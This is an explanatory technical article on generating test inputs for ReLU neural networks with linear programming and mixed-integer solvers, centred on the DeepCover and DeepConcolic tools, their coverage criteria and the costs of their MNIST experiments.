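# Generating Test Inputs for Neural Networks with Linear Programming and Exact Solvers, and Why It Is Hard to Scale

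## Neural networks, linear programs and test coverage

Test generation for neural networks means automatically constructing inputs that make a trained network behave in a chosen way, such as activating a particular internal unit or giving a different answer after a barely visible change to a picture. Engineers want such inputs because accuracy on an ordinary sample of data reveals little about rare cases, which matter a great deal in a car or an aircraft. One family of methods uses mathematical optimisation. The tester writes the desired behaviour as linear equations and inequalities and gives them to a general-purpose solver, the same software that companies use to plan production and staff rotas. Given enough time, the solver either finds an input that satisfies all the conditions or proves that none exists. That proof makes these methods attractive, but in the worst case the solving time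 doubles with every neuron whose behaviour the tester does not fix in advance.

### ReLU networks and their linear pieces

A plain feedforward network takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of an image, and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then sums the results and a constant called the bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, the neuron then applies a nonlinear function to that sum, most commonly the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during testing. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU, and the class with the highest value is the prediction.

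Without the ReLUs, the layers would collapse into a single linear function plus a constant, as Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025) note in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the links between neural networks and linear optimisation. The ReLUs make the network piecewise linear. A neuron is active when its sum is positive, and an input's activation pattern is the list of which hidden neurons are active. While the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always copies its sum or always outputs zero, and both operations are linear.

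*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its method on a network small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and zero biases. The first-layer neurons are F1, F2 and F3, with outputs f1, f2 and f3 after the ReLU, and the second-layer neurons are G1, G2 and G3. The rows of the second-layer weight matrix are (2, 3, −1), (−7, 6, 4) and (1, −5, 9). Each row holds the weights from one first-layer neuron, so the sum for G1 is 2f1 − 7f2 + f3. At the input (0.1, 0), the network computes the following.

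| Neuron | Weighted sum | Sum at (0.1, 0) | After ReLU | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 4a + b | 0.4 | 0.4 | active |
| F2 | −2b | 0 | 0 | inactive |
| F3 | −a + b | −0.1 | 0 | inactive |
| G1 | 2·f1 − 7·f2 + f3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | active |
| G2 | 3·f1 + 6·f2 − 5·f3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | active |
| G3 | −f1 + 4·f2 + 9·f3 | −0.4 | 0 | inactive |

(Sun and colleagues count a sum of exactly zero as active, so F2 has the opposite state in their account. The choice matters only on the border between two pieces, where the linear functions on either side give the same output anyway.)

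If a and b vary while the pattern stays as it is in the table, F2 and F3 contribute nothing, so the second-layer sums reduce to 8a + 2b, 12a + 3b and −4a − b, all linear in the two inputs. The inputs that share this pattern satisfy 4a + b > 0, −2b ≤ 0 and −a + b ≤ 0, and the second layer's conditions follow from these. They form the wedge to the right of the origin between the horizontal axis and the diagonal b = a. The boundary of each inequality is a straight line. With hundreds of inputs, each boundary is a flat surface of higher dimension, and the region is a polyhedron, a body with flat faces. The class scores are also linear inside the region, so requiring one class to score at least as high as another adds just one more linear inequality.

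A network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns, so the example has up to 64. Most of them never occur. F1, F2 and F3 cannot all be active, because that would require a < b < 0, and then 4a + b could not be positive. All three are inactive only at the point (0, 0). Each of the other six first-layer patterns occurs over a region of the plane. Across both layers, 12 of the 64 patterns occur over a region with nonzero area.

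Geometry explains part of the shortfall. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, as Huchette and colleagues point out, and here there are only six because zero biases force all the lines through the origin. This limit disappears as the number of inputs grows, since n cuts in a space of n or more dimensions can produce all 2ⁿ combinations. The smallest network in the experiments of Sun and colleagues classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images, and has hidden layers of 67, 22 and 63 neurons, which could in principle form about 6 × 10⁴⁵ patterns. With 784 pixels as inputs, dimension alone rules out none of the 2⁶⁷ patterns in the first layer. Many combinations with deeper layers are still impossible, because a first-layer pattern with few active neurons restricts how much the next layer can vary. Even counting the regions of a given trained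 network is #P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in #P, a standard class of counting problems.

### Linear programs and whole-number variables

A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising a linear function of real-valued variables under linear constraints. A small example is to minimise x + y subject to x + 2y ≥ 4, 3x + y ≥ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. The minimum is 2.8, at x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, which is the corner where the lines x + 2y = 4 and 3x + y = 6 cross. The best point of an LP is typically at a corner of the permitted region, so the simplex method, the classic algorithm, searches by moving from corner to corner.

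Computers can solve large LPs efficiently. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan showed that an algorithm can solve any LP in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. His method was slow in practice, but Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm was both polynomial and reasonably fast. Today's solvers include its descendants, called interior-point or barrier methods, alongside simplex. Once a tester fixes the activation pattern, the search for an input becomes an LP, which can be solved quickly for networks of modest size.

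If the tester does not know which pattern the wanted input has, the on/off state of each neuron becomes an unknown too, and a variable restricted to 0 or 1 can represent it. An LP in which some variables must be whole numbers is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). *Mixed Integer Programming*, an introduction by the solver company Gurobi, describes MILPs as NP-hard, unlike LPs. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

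Solvers attack MILPs by branch and bound. Suppose x and y in the small example must be whole numbers. The solver first drops that requirement and solves the plain LP. This is a relaxation, an easier problem that allows every solution of the original and some that are not solutions of it, so its optimum of 2.8 is a floor: no whole-number solution can cost less. Since x = 1.6 is not allowed, the solver splits the problem in two, one half with x ≥ 2 and the other with x ≤ 1. The LP for x ≥ 2 has its optimum at (2, 1), with a total of 3. Both values are whole, so this becomes the best solution so far, which solver manuals call the incumbent. The LP for x ≤ 1 cannot get below 4. Everything in that half is worse than the incumbent, and the solver discards it without looking further. The search is over, and it has proved that 3 is optimal. (Rounding 1.6 and 1.2 would have given the same point here.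 But rounding proves nothing, and in many problems the rounded point breaks a constraint.)

For larger problems, the solver repeats these steps down a tree of cases. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming Basics* lists three ways a branch can close: its relaxation has no solution, the relaxation's optimum is worse than the incumbent, or that optimum is already whole. For a 0/1 variable, the two branches fix it at 0 and at 1, as IBM's *Branch and cut in CPLEX* explains. With n such variables the full tree has 2ⁿ ends, so solving large problems depends on closing branches early, which in turn depends on how closely the relaxation follows the original problem. Solvers tighten the relaxation with cuts, which are extra constraints that remove fractional points but no whole-number ones. IBM's example is 20x + 25y + 30z ≤ 40, with x, y and z each 0 or 1. Setting any two of them to 1 exceeds 40, so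 the solver can add x + y + z ≤ 1. This cut excludes fractional points such as (0, 0.4, 1), which the original constraint allows.

CPLEX, from IBM, and Gurobi, from the company of the same name, are the main commercial solvers used in work on neural networks. The user declares the variables and their ranges, marks which ones must be whole numbers, and states the objective and the constraints, usually from a Python or C++ program. The solver then simplifies the problem, chooses the branches, adds the cuts and spreads the work over processor cores. It also tracks the gap between the incumbent and the best total still possible. By default CPLEX stops when this gap falls below 0.01%, but a user can instead set a time limit and take the best solution found by then. Gurobi's *What Is MILP?* adds that the guarantee is "subject to numerical tolerances". Solvers calculate with rounded decimals, so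 they can put a neuron whose sum is very close to zero on the wrong side of zero. A careful tester therefore runs every returned input through the actual network.

IBM caps the free edition of CPLEX at 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, and the pixels of one MNIST image take up 784 of those variables before any neurons are added. Paying customers have no such cap, but each extra 0/1 variable can still double the number of cases in the solver's search tree. Gurobi (2025) reported a speed gain of 8.2% for version 13.0 over 12.0 on mixed-integer problems that take more than a second, and 15.9% on those that take more than 100 seconds. Gurobi (2026) again advertised marked speed-ups for version 14.0, which came out in November 2026. Such gains add up over years of releases, but in the worst case each release's gain is too small to offset the doubling caused by a single extra neuron.

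Given enough time, an exact method either finds an input that meets the stated constraints or proves that none exists. Branch and bound on a faithful description of the network is exact, apart from rounding. Approximate methods do not provide this proof. The usual one computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises some quantity fastest, then takes a step in that direction and repeats. Each step takes little compute even with millions of neurons, but if the search fails, the tester cannot tell whether the wanted input does not exist or is just hard to reach. An LP with a fixed activation pattern falls between exact and approximate methods. Sun and colleagues say their LP approach is guaranteed to return a pair of test inputs whenever one exists. Strictly, each LP covers only the pattern written into it, so an LP without a solution does not rule out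 a solution under another pattern.

### Test inputs, oracles and coverage

A test input is whatever a tester feeds to a program, and it is of little use until someone can judge the result. A procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect is called a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. The oracle for a program that sorts a list is easy to write, because anyone can check that the output is in order. Barr and colleagues observe that when there is no specification to check against, a person has to judge the output as a last resort.

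Neural networks are nearly always in that position. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018), in *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, attribute this to the fact that a network learns its rules from data instead of having programmers write them, so no complete specification exists. If a solver produces ten thousand new images, they therefore come without labels. Paying people to label them is expensive, and for some tasks people struggle to determine the right label. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, give the example of deciding whether an executable file is malicious, which even a security professional has trouble doing without running the file.

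Testers usually start from a seed input, an existing example with a known label that the network classifies correctly, and derive a new input from it. If the new input is close enough to the seed, its correct label should be the same, so a different prediction counts as a fault. A very close input that the network misclassifies in this way is called an adversarial example, and most of the "bugs" in this literature are of this kind. DeepXplore instead compares several networks built for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree.

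The tester needs a way to measure how close two inputs are. Solver-based work commonly uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change made to any single input value. Between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) the two changes are 0.1 and 1, so the distance is 1. This measure is popular partly because it suits an LP. The tester adds one variable t, requires every input value to lie within t of the seed's value, and asks the solver to minimise t. Ordinary straight-line distance involves squares, which an LP does not allow. The L-infinity distance is a crude stand-in for human judgement, because dimming a whole image by 0.1 and speckling it with random changes of plus or minus 0.1 count as equally large changes, though the results look very different. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on the best measure, and that the permitted distance depends on the problem. If it is set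 too high, some of the "faults" will be images that a person would relabel as well. At any setting, the tester cannot use this oracle to judge the network's output on inputs far from every labelled example.

Software engineers use coverage criteria to decide which inputs to generate and when to stop. A coverage criterion lists the internal behaviours that a set of tests should trigger, and the score is the share of them triggered. Statement coverage, for example, is the share of a program's statements that at least one test executes. It works poorly for neural networks, because their code performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons.

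They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold, often zero, for at least one test input. The paper's formula has "for all" inputs, but the surrounding text and the algorithm show that this should be "at least one". In the example network, the input (0.1, 0) activates three of the six neurons (F1, G1 and G2), so the coverage is 50%.

Neuron coverage is the simplest such criterion and is very easy to satisfy. In the example network, the active neurons are F1, F3, G1 and G3 at (0, 1), and F2, G2 and G3 at (0, −1). These two inputs achieve 100% neuron coverage but visit only two of the network's 12 regions. Sun and colleagues report much the same for real networks, where a handful of ordinary images is enough. At the opposite extreme, a tester could require one test for every reachable activation pattern, which is feasible with 12 regions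 but infeasible for the digit classifier with 152 hidden neurons. Experiments are needed to determine whether a higher score on any of these criteria goes with finding more faults. Researchers have mostly used solvers for criteria between the two extremes, which concern combinations of neurons, such as a neuron in one layer and a neuron it feeds in the next.

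## Linear programs for covering neuron pairs: DeepCover

One criterion for such combinations comes from aircraft software. In 2018, Sun and colleagues adapted it to neural networks and released DeepCover, a tool that generates the tests with linear programs. For each neuron pair, meaning two connected neurons in adjacent layers, DeepCover searches for two inputs such that both neurons change state when one input replaces the other. According to the *DeepCover* README, a neuron's state cannot change without a cause, so a test set should cover each change along with its immediate causes. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, a revised version that Sun, Huang and colleagues presented in 2019, has the same core but makes a stronger claim about what the linear programs guarantee.

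### From aircraft software to neurons

The aviation criterion is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression in a program, and its conditions are the comparisons inside it. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define MC/DC as requiring tests to show that each condition independently and correctly affects the outcome of its decision. An example from the 2019 version has the form (P or Q) and R, where each letter stands for a comparison such as "this number is greater than 3", and four tests are enough to satisfy MC/DC for it.

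| Test | P | Q | R | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in P, and the outcome changes, so they show the effect of P. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for Q, and tests 1 and 4 for R. Tests 1 and 2 alone would make every condition and the decision take both values, but a faulty program that checked only R would pass both. Trying all combinations would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, for which 11 tests are often enough to satisfy MC/DC.

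Safety-critical software in commercial transport aircraft has to meet the MC/DC criterion, according to Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The paper also cites an industry survey in which many developers considered MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive. Sun and colleagues cite *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001) for the definition. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues from NASA, Boeing, the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the US aviation regulator wrote that tutorial. A test method for neural networks that resembled MC/DC would therefore look familiar to the people who certify aircraft.

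To apply the coverage criterion to neural networks, Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding it from the previous layer as its conditions. Whether a neuron is active or inactive corresponds to whether a condition is true or false. Pixels do not count as conditions, so the pairs start in the first hidden layer. Output neurons count as decisions, and since they have no ReLU, their state is the sign of the class score.

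Two inputs achieve sign-sign coverage of a neuron pair if they meet these requirements:

- the condition neuron is active for one input and inactive for the other;
- every other neuron in the condition neuron's layer has the same state for both inputs;
- the decision neuron is active for one input and inactive for the other.

All other neurons are unconstrained, including the others in the decision neuron's layer. The coverage score is the share of neuron pairs for which the test set contains two such inputs.

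For the small network with inputs a and b, Sun and colleagues use the example inputs (a, b) = (0.1, 0) and (0, −1). From the first input to the second, the sum for F1 goes from 0.4 to −1 and the sum for G1 from 0.8 to −14, so both neurons switch off. F3 stays inactive, and F2 stays active because its sum goes from 0, which counts as active here, to 2. The inputs therefore cover the pair (F1, G1). They also cover (F1, G3), since the sum for G3 rises from −0.4 to 8.

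According to Sun and colleagues, sign-sign coverage provides evidence that the condition neuron's flip independently affects the decision neuron. In their own example, however, a different neuron, F2, switches off the decision neuron G1 without changing state itself. The sum for G1 is 2f1 − 7f2 + f3. If the condition neuron F1 had kept its output of 0.4 while F2 rose to 2, the sum would have been 0.8 − 14 = −13.2, and G1 would still have switched off. If F1 had switched off while F2 stayed at 0, the sum would have been 0, which counts as active. In MC/DC, a condition cannot affect the decision without changing state, because it is either true or false, whereas the output of an active neuron can grow without limit. Covering a neuron pair therefore shows that two neurons changed state together while the rest of the first one's layer kept its states, but not that one change caused the other.

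Three further criteria deal with changes in size. The 2018 paper calls the first of them distance-sign coverage.

| Criterion | Condition neuron's layer | Decision neuron | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | only the condition neuron flips | flips | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1): F1 and G1 flip |
| Value-sign | values change, no neuron flips | flips | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1): G3 goes from 8 to −0.5 |
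| Sign-value | only the condition neuron flips | keeps its state, but its value changes a lot | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1): G2 goes from 12 to 2.1 |
| Value-value | values change, no neuron flips | keeps its state, but its value changes a lot | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5): G3 goes from 8 to 2.7 |

The tester decides what "a lot" means. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues used a factor of two for sign-value coverage and five for value-value coverage, which they admit are empirical choices. They set no minimum for the change in the condition neuron's layer. Without one, value-sign and value-value coverage no longer depend on which condition neuron the pair contains, so one success covers every pair with the same decision neuron. High scores on these two criteria are therefore much easier to reach than you would expect from the number of pairs.

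### The linear program for one pair

DeepCover starts from a seed input and records its activation pattern. It then writes an LP whose variables include the pixels of the new input, along with the weighted sum u and the output v of each neuron that matters for the pair. For every such neuron, one equation sets u equal to the bias plus the weighted outputs of the previous layer. The remaining constraints depend on the state that the neuron should have:

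- for an active neuron, u ≥ 0 and v = u;
- for an inactive neuron, u < 0 and v = 0.

DeepCover chooses between the two lines for each neuron before the solver starts, so the constraints and objective are all linear. Most neurons get the constraints for their state at the seed, but the condition neuron and the decision neuron get those for the opposite state. The program minimises the L-infinity distance from the seed, using the extra variable t described earlier.

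The LP contains only the layers up to and including the condition neuron's layer, plus the decision neuron. Leaving out the later layers makes the program smaller and less constrained, but it also means the LP doesn't constrain the predicted class. DeepCover checks whether the class has changed by running the network on the new input after solving the LP, so any adversarial examples are a by-product of the search for coverage. To require a different class, the LP would need one more inequality, and it would also have to include every layer and fix the state of every hidden neuron.

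For the pair (F1, G1) and the seed (0.1, 0), the LP is short enough to solve by hand.

| Neuron | State at the seed | State wanted | Constraint | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | active | inactive | 4a + b < 0 | f1 = 0 |
| F2 | active (sum of 0) | active | −2b ≥ 0 | f2 = −2b |
| F3 | inactive | inactive | −a + b < 0 | f3 = 0 |
| G1 | active | inactive | 2f1 − 7f2 + f3 < 0 | not needed |

With the outputs filled in, the condition for G1 becomes 14b < 0, so b must be negative, and F2's condition then holds automatically. F3's condition, b < a, plays no part near the best solution. What remains is 4a + b < 0 and b < 0. Within distance t of the seed, a is at least 0.1 − t and b is at least −t, so 4a + b is at least 0.4 − 5t. This can be negative only if t is greater than 0.08. The best inputs therefore lie just beyond (0.02, −0.08), at a distance of barely more than 0.08. The hand-picked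 partner (0, −1) is at a distance of 1, over twelve times as far. (Sun and colleagues chose it for its simple numbers and note that their algorithms find much better pairs.)

Strictly speaking, this problem has no best solution. At (0.02, −0.08) the sum for F1 is exactly 0, which still counts as active, and for any input slightly beyond that point there is another closer to the seed. LP solvers accept only ≤, ≥ and =, so the program must replace "< 0" with "≤ −ε" for a small positive ε. With ε = 0.001, the solver would return (0.0198, −0.0802), where the sum for F1 is −0.001 and the sum for G1 is about −1.12. The margin must be larger than the solver's rounding tolerance, which is one millionth by default in CPLEX, or the neuron's sum may be on the wrong side of zero at the returned input. A margin that is too large rules out valid inputs.

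The treatment of zero also matters here because the seed lies exactly on F2's boundary. If a sum of zero counted as inactive, F2 would have to stay inactive, which requires b ≥ 0. F3 would still require b ≤ a, so a, b and 4a + b would all have to be non-negative, and the same LP would have no solution. Exact zeros are rare with trained weights and real images, but inputs very close to a boundary are common, because the solution to an LP that minimises distance tends to lie at one.

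### Results on ten digit classifiers

Sun and colleagues tested the method on ten fully connected networks with randomly chosen layer sizes, each at least 97% accurate on the MNIST handwritten digits. In the table below, the layer sizes determine the number of pairs, and the adversarial share is the percentage of generated test pairs that were adversarial examples.

| Network | Hidden layers | Neuron pairs | Sign-sign coverage | Adversarial share |
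|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 67, 22, 63 | 3,490 | 99.7% | 18.9% |
| N2 | 59, 94, 56, 45 | 13,780 | 98.5% | 9.5% |
| N3 | 72, 61, 70, 77 | 14,822 | 99.4% | 7.1% |
| N4 | 65, 99, 87, 23, 31 | 18,072 | 98.4% | 7.1% |
| N5 | 49, 61, 90, 21, 48 | 11,857 | 89.1% | 11.4% |
| N6 | 97, 83, 32 | 11,027 | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| N7 | 33, 95, 67, 43, 76 | 16,409 | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| N8 | 78, 62, 73, 47 | 13,263 | 99.8% | 8.4% |
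| N9 | 87, 33, 62 | 5,537 | 100.0% | 12.0% |
| N10 | 76, 55, 74, 98, 75 | 23,602 | 86.7% | 5.8% |

Coverage is nearly complete on the networks with three or four hidden layers. All three scores below 90% are from networks with five, though N4 also has five and reaches 98.4%. Sun and colleagues examined individual layers in the last three networks and found that pairs can become harder to cover deeper in the network. One would expect this from the encoding, because the LP for a deeper pair must keep more neurons in the states they had at the seed. Most of the adversarial examples came from pairs in the middle layers.

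Scores on the three variants were higher, reaching at least 99.1% for value-sign, 98.3% for sign-value and 93.9% for value-value coverage. Their adversarial shares ranged from 2.4% to 21.1%.

As a baseline, Sun and colleagues tried random sampling with 100,000 samples per network, and it succeeded on only one of the ten networks. This is expected, because two unrelated images usually differ in the states of many neurons in a layer, while sign-sign coverage allows exactly one to differ. The comparison shows that a directed search is necessary, but random sampling is a weak baseline, so we can conclude little from it about how an LP compares with other directed searches.

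Real images do better than random ones, but still not well. In the 2019 version, Sun and colleagues measured coverage on the MNIST validation images, starting with the zeros and adding one digit at a time. The zeros alone brought neuron coverage above 90%. Sign-sign coverage rose steadily as digits were added, but reached only roughly 30% or less with all 10,000 images, so the LP calls account for most of the coverage in the table. Sun and colleagues conclude that sign-sign coverage reflects how varied a test set is. The experiment does not quite establish this, because each new digit also added about 1,000 images, and more images would raise coverage even without more variety, especially when the criterion compares pairs of inputs.

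The adversarial shares also need some care, because they depend on the permitted distance. Instead of setting one cut-off, Sun and colleagues plot the distances of the adversarial examples for the last three networks, on a scale from 0 to 0.3, where 1 is the difference between black and white. A pixel change near 0.3 is plainly visible. (The 2019 text says that a more robust network has mostly adversarial examples at small distances. This must be a slip, since a network that a tiny change can fool is less robust, and the earlier text has it the right way round.)

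### What the solver calls cost

The LP solver is IBM's CPLEX, according to both the README and the 2019 version. Sun and colleagues ran the MNIST experiments on a MacBook Pro with a 2.5 GHz processor and 8 GB of memory. They timed the LPs for pairs at different depths in three of the networks, averaging each time over 100 runs. The results for N10, the largest network, were as follows.

| Layer of the condition neuron | Variables | Constraints | Seconds per call |
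|---|---|---|---|
| 1st hidden | 862 | 3,290 | 0.49 |
| 2nd hidden | 917 | 3,400 | 0.71 |
| 3rd hidden | 991 | 3,548 | 0.75 |
| 4th hidden | 1,089 | 3,744 | 0.82 |
| 5th hidden | 1,164 | 3,894 | 0.94 |

The 862 variables are the 784 pixels, the 76 neurons of the first hidden layer, the decision neuron and the distance t. Each neuron needs only one variable because, once its state is fixed, its output v is either u or zero. There are four constraints per pixel and two per neuron. Two of the four tie the pixel to t, and the other two presumably keep the pixel between 0 and 1. By this count, most of each program's variables and constraints come from the image, and a deeper pair adds only one variable and two constraints per extra neuron. From the shallowest pairs to the deepest, the number of variables grows by about a third and the solving time nearly doubles. Even the smallest of these LPs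 has more than three times as many constraints as the free edition of CPLEX accepts.

Each call takes a second or less, but a network has many pairs, and DeepCover tries up to 40 randomly chosen seeds for each. N10 has 23,602 pairs, of which DeepCover covered 20,459. The other 3,143 pairs used all 40 seeds without producing a test, for a total of 125,720 calls. At an average of about 0.74 seconds per call, those took roughly 26 hours. The covered pairs needed at least one call each, which adds another 4 hours. N10 therefore took 30 hours or more, most of it spent on pairs that yielded no test. If the covered pairs had also needed all 40 seeds, the total would have been about eight days.

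These totals are estimates. They assume that a call without a solution takes as long as a successful one, although solvers can sometimes detect a contradiction almost at once. They also assume that the calls run one after another. No call depends on another, so a machine with 32 cores could in principle finish the 30 hours of work in about one hour. With an adversarial share of 5.8%, or close to 1,200 examples, the 30 hours come to about a minute and a half of solver time per adversarial example.

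Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of pairs and makes each LP larger. Sun and colleagues therefore propose testing, for each decision neuron, only the ten condition neurons whose connections to it have the largest absolute weights. They reason that a neuron with a large weight is likely to have more influence. N10 has 312 decision neurons, counting the ten outputs, so this leaves 3,120 pairs. At the same success rate, the estimate drops from 30 hours to about 4.

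Across the ten networks, the shortcut changed coverage and adversarial shares by no more than a few percentage points, and Sun and colleagues call the results comparable. But the percentages with and without the shortcut are based on different lists of pairs. In N10, the shortcut drops 87% of the pairs, and a similar adversarial share among far fewer tests means far fewer adversarial examples. The shortcut seems reasonable as a quick first pass, but it gives no information about the pairs it leaves out.

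### Pairs that the linear program misses

The LP is stricter than sign-sign coverage. The criterion restricts only the condition neuron's layer and the decision neuron, while the LP also fixes the state of every neuron in the layers before them. The solver therefore cannot find an input that meets the criterion but changes a state in an earlier layer. The 2018 paper correctly describes the encoding as "even stronger" than the criterion, but the 2019 version's guarantee that the method returns an input pair "as long as one exists" does not always hold.

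In the small network, all three second-layer neurons are active at (0.1, 0.5), with sums of 2.2, 0.7 and 2.7. At (0, −1), their sums are −14, 12 and 8, so only G1 has changed state. If some output neuron also changes sign between these inputs, they cover the pair of G1 and that output neuron. An LP with (0.1, 0.5) as the seed cannot find (0, −1) or any other partner that covers this pair. The LP fixes the first-layer neurons in their seed states, with F1 and F3 active and F2 inactive, so the sum for G1 is 2f1 + f3. Neither term can be negative, so G1 cannot switch off. It switches off at (0, −1) only because all three first-layer neurons change state between the two inputs.

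A different seed can avoid this problem. At (0.21, −0.1), all three second-layer neurons are again active, but the active first-layer neurons are now F1 and F2. The sum for G1 is 8a + 16b, or 0.08, and lowering both inputs by slightly more than 0.0033 makes it negative without changing the state of any first-layer neuron. Trying many seeds therefore helps, but 40 failures are still only weak evidence that a pair cannot be covered. For each of the 3,143 uncovered pairs in N10, either no suitable inputs exist or the search never started from a suitable seed, and the LP results don't show which. The score of 86.7% is therefore a lower bound on the share of pairs that some test could cover.

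The guarantee does hold, for a given seed, when the condition neuron is in the first hidden layer. There are no earlier layers to fix, so the LP matches the criterion except for rounding and the small margin ε. For deeper pairs, the same guarantee would require a 0/1 variable for every earlier neuron, which would turn the LP into a MILP.

### The claim to handle over 10,000 neurons

Sun and colleagues also write that their method can handle networks with more than 10,000 hidden neurons, while methods based on MILP and on logic solvers can, they say, handle only a few hundred. The ten networks above have between 152 and 378 hidden neurons, so they are too small to support the claim about 10,000.

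Sun and colleagues used one convolutional network for MNIST. In a convolutional layer, the neurons form grids called feature maps. Each neuron connects only to a small patch of the previous layer, and all the neurons in a map share the same weights. The network has 20 maps of 24 by 24 neurons in its first layer, 40 maps of 8 by 8 in its second, and a fully connected layer of 128, for a total of 14,208 hidden neurons. They tested the neuron pairs linking one first-layer map to each of two second-layer maps. Coverage was 99.7% for both combinations, and the adversarial shares were 1.6% and 1.5%.

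The two layers contain 800 such combinations of maps, so the experiment covered 0.25% of them. All the tested pairs start in the first hidden layer, which is the easiest case because the LP has no earlier layer to fix. Each first-layer neuron has only 25 incoming weights, compared with 784 in the fully connected networks, so its equation is much shorter. The result shows that the solver can handle selected pairs in a network of this size, but not that DeepCover could process all of the network's pairs or do as well on the deeper ones.

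The comparison with other methods is also uneven because the methods solve different problems. Each of DeepCover's LPs accounts for one activation pattern, while a program that proves a property for every input in a region has to account for all the patterns that occur there.

The experiment is more convincing as a comparison of two networks. Sun and colleagues ran the same tests on a much simpler convolutional network with 1,536 hidden neurons. Coverage was 100%, but the adversarial shares were 7.6% and 6.8%, more than four times as high as for the first network. A standard gradient attack, which distorts each validation image in a single step, also fooled the simpler network more often. The LP tests therefore ranked the two networks correctly, although the gradient attack produced the same ranking without solver calls.

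In the 2019 version, Sun and colleagues recommend the LPs for small to medium-sized networks. They say the LPs do not apply to very large networks, or to networks that use the smooth functions tanh or sigmoid instead of the ReLU. For VGG16, a large image classifier, they replaced the LPs with a gradient search, which is not guaranteed to find a pair.

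## Alternating execution and solving: DeepConcolic

DeepCover chooses its seed inputs at random, so it can spend most of its solver time on neuron pairs that never yield a test. Its successor, DeepConcolic, first runs its existing tests through the network and uses the results to decide where to call the solver next. In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) adapted the idea from concolic ("concrete" plus "symbolic") testing, an established technique for ordinary programs.

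### Concolic testing in ordinary programs

Suppose a program reads a whole number x, computes 3x + 7 and crashes if the result is exactly 1,000. If x is a 32-bit integer, a random test has about a one in four billion chance of causing the crash. A concolic tester can start with any input, say x = 5. It runs the program normally (the concrete part) while recording each value as a formula in x (the symbolic part). This run takes the branch where 3x + 7 ≠ 1,000. The tester negates that condition, gives 3x + 7 = 1,000 to a solver and gets back x = 331, which causes the crash.

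A real program has many branches. To leave the current path at the fifth branch, the tester keeps the conditions of the first four, negates the fifth and drops the rest, since the new path may never reach those later branches. It then runs the program on the solver's answer, records the branches on the new path, and repeats. Each solver call covers only one path, so its formula is much simpler than one describing the whole program. But the number of paths grows quickly, and 20 independent if statements in a row give more than a million. According to *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026), the first concolic tools were DART and CUTE, both from 2005, and both were limited by this growth in paths and by their solvers. Sun and colleagues consider the rule for choosing the next path the key factor in how well concolic testing performs.

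Each ReLU acts like an if statement that checks the sign of a sum, so an activation pattern corresponds to a path through a program. The LP for activating a chosen neuron has the same form as a concolic path condition: it keeps the state of every neuron in the earlier layers, reverses the state of the chosen neuron and leaves the others free. There are far too many patterns to try them all, so DeepConcolic works through a list of coverage requirements instead.

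### The loop, step by step

The tester supplies a network, one or more seed inputs and the requirements. Each requirement is a formula that is true if an input (or a pair of inputs) with certain properties exists. Neuron coverage has one requirement per hidden neuron, and sign-sign coverage has one per neuron pair. Neuron boundary coverage has two per neuron, because one test must push the neuron's sum above an upper bound and another must push it below a lower bound. Testers usually take these bounds from the range of values the training data produces. Checking whether a given set of tests meets a requirement is quick, but deciding whether any set could meet it is NP-complete.

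DeepConcolic then proceeds as follows.

1. It runs the existing tests and crosses off every requirement that they meet.
2. It scores how close each test comes to meeting each remaining requirement, and picks the test and requirement with the best score.
3. It starts from that test and searches for a new input that meets the requirement, using an LP solver or another search method.
4. It adds the new input to the tests if the input lies within a set distance of some labelled example, such as a training image. Otherwise it ranks and searches again, and when it reaches a cost limit it marks the requirement as failed.
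5. It stops when it has met every requirement or marked it as failed.

Every accepted input can serve as the starting point for another, so small changes could add up over many rounds. Step 4 guards against this by measuring distance from the labelled examples, not from the previous test. After the loop ends, a separate oracle compares the predicted class of each test with that of the nearest labelled example. If the classes differ, the test counts as an adversarial example.

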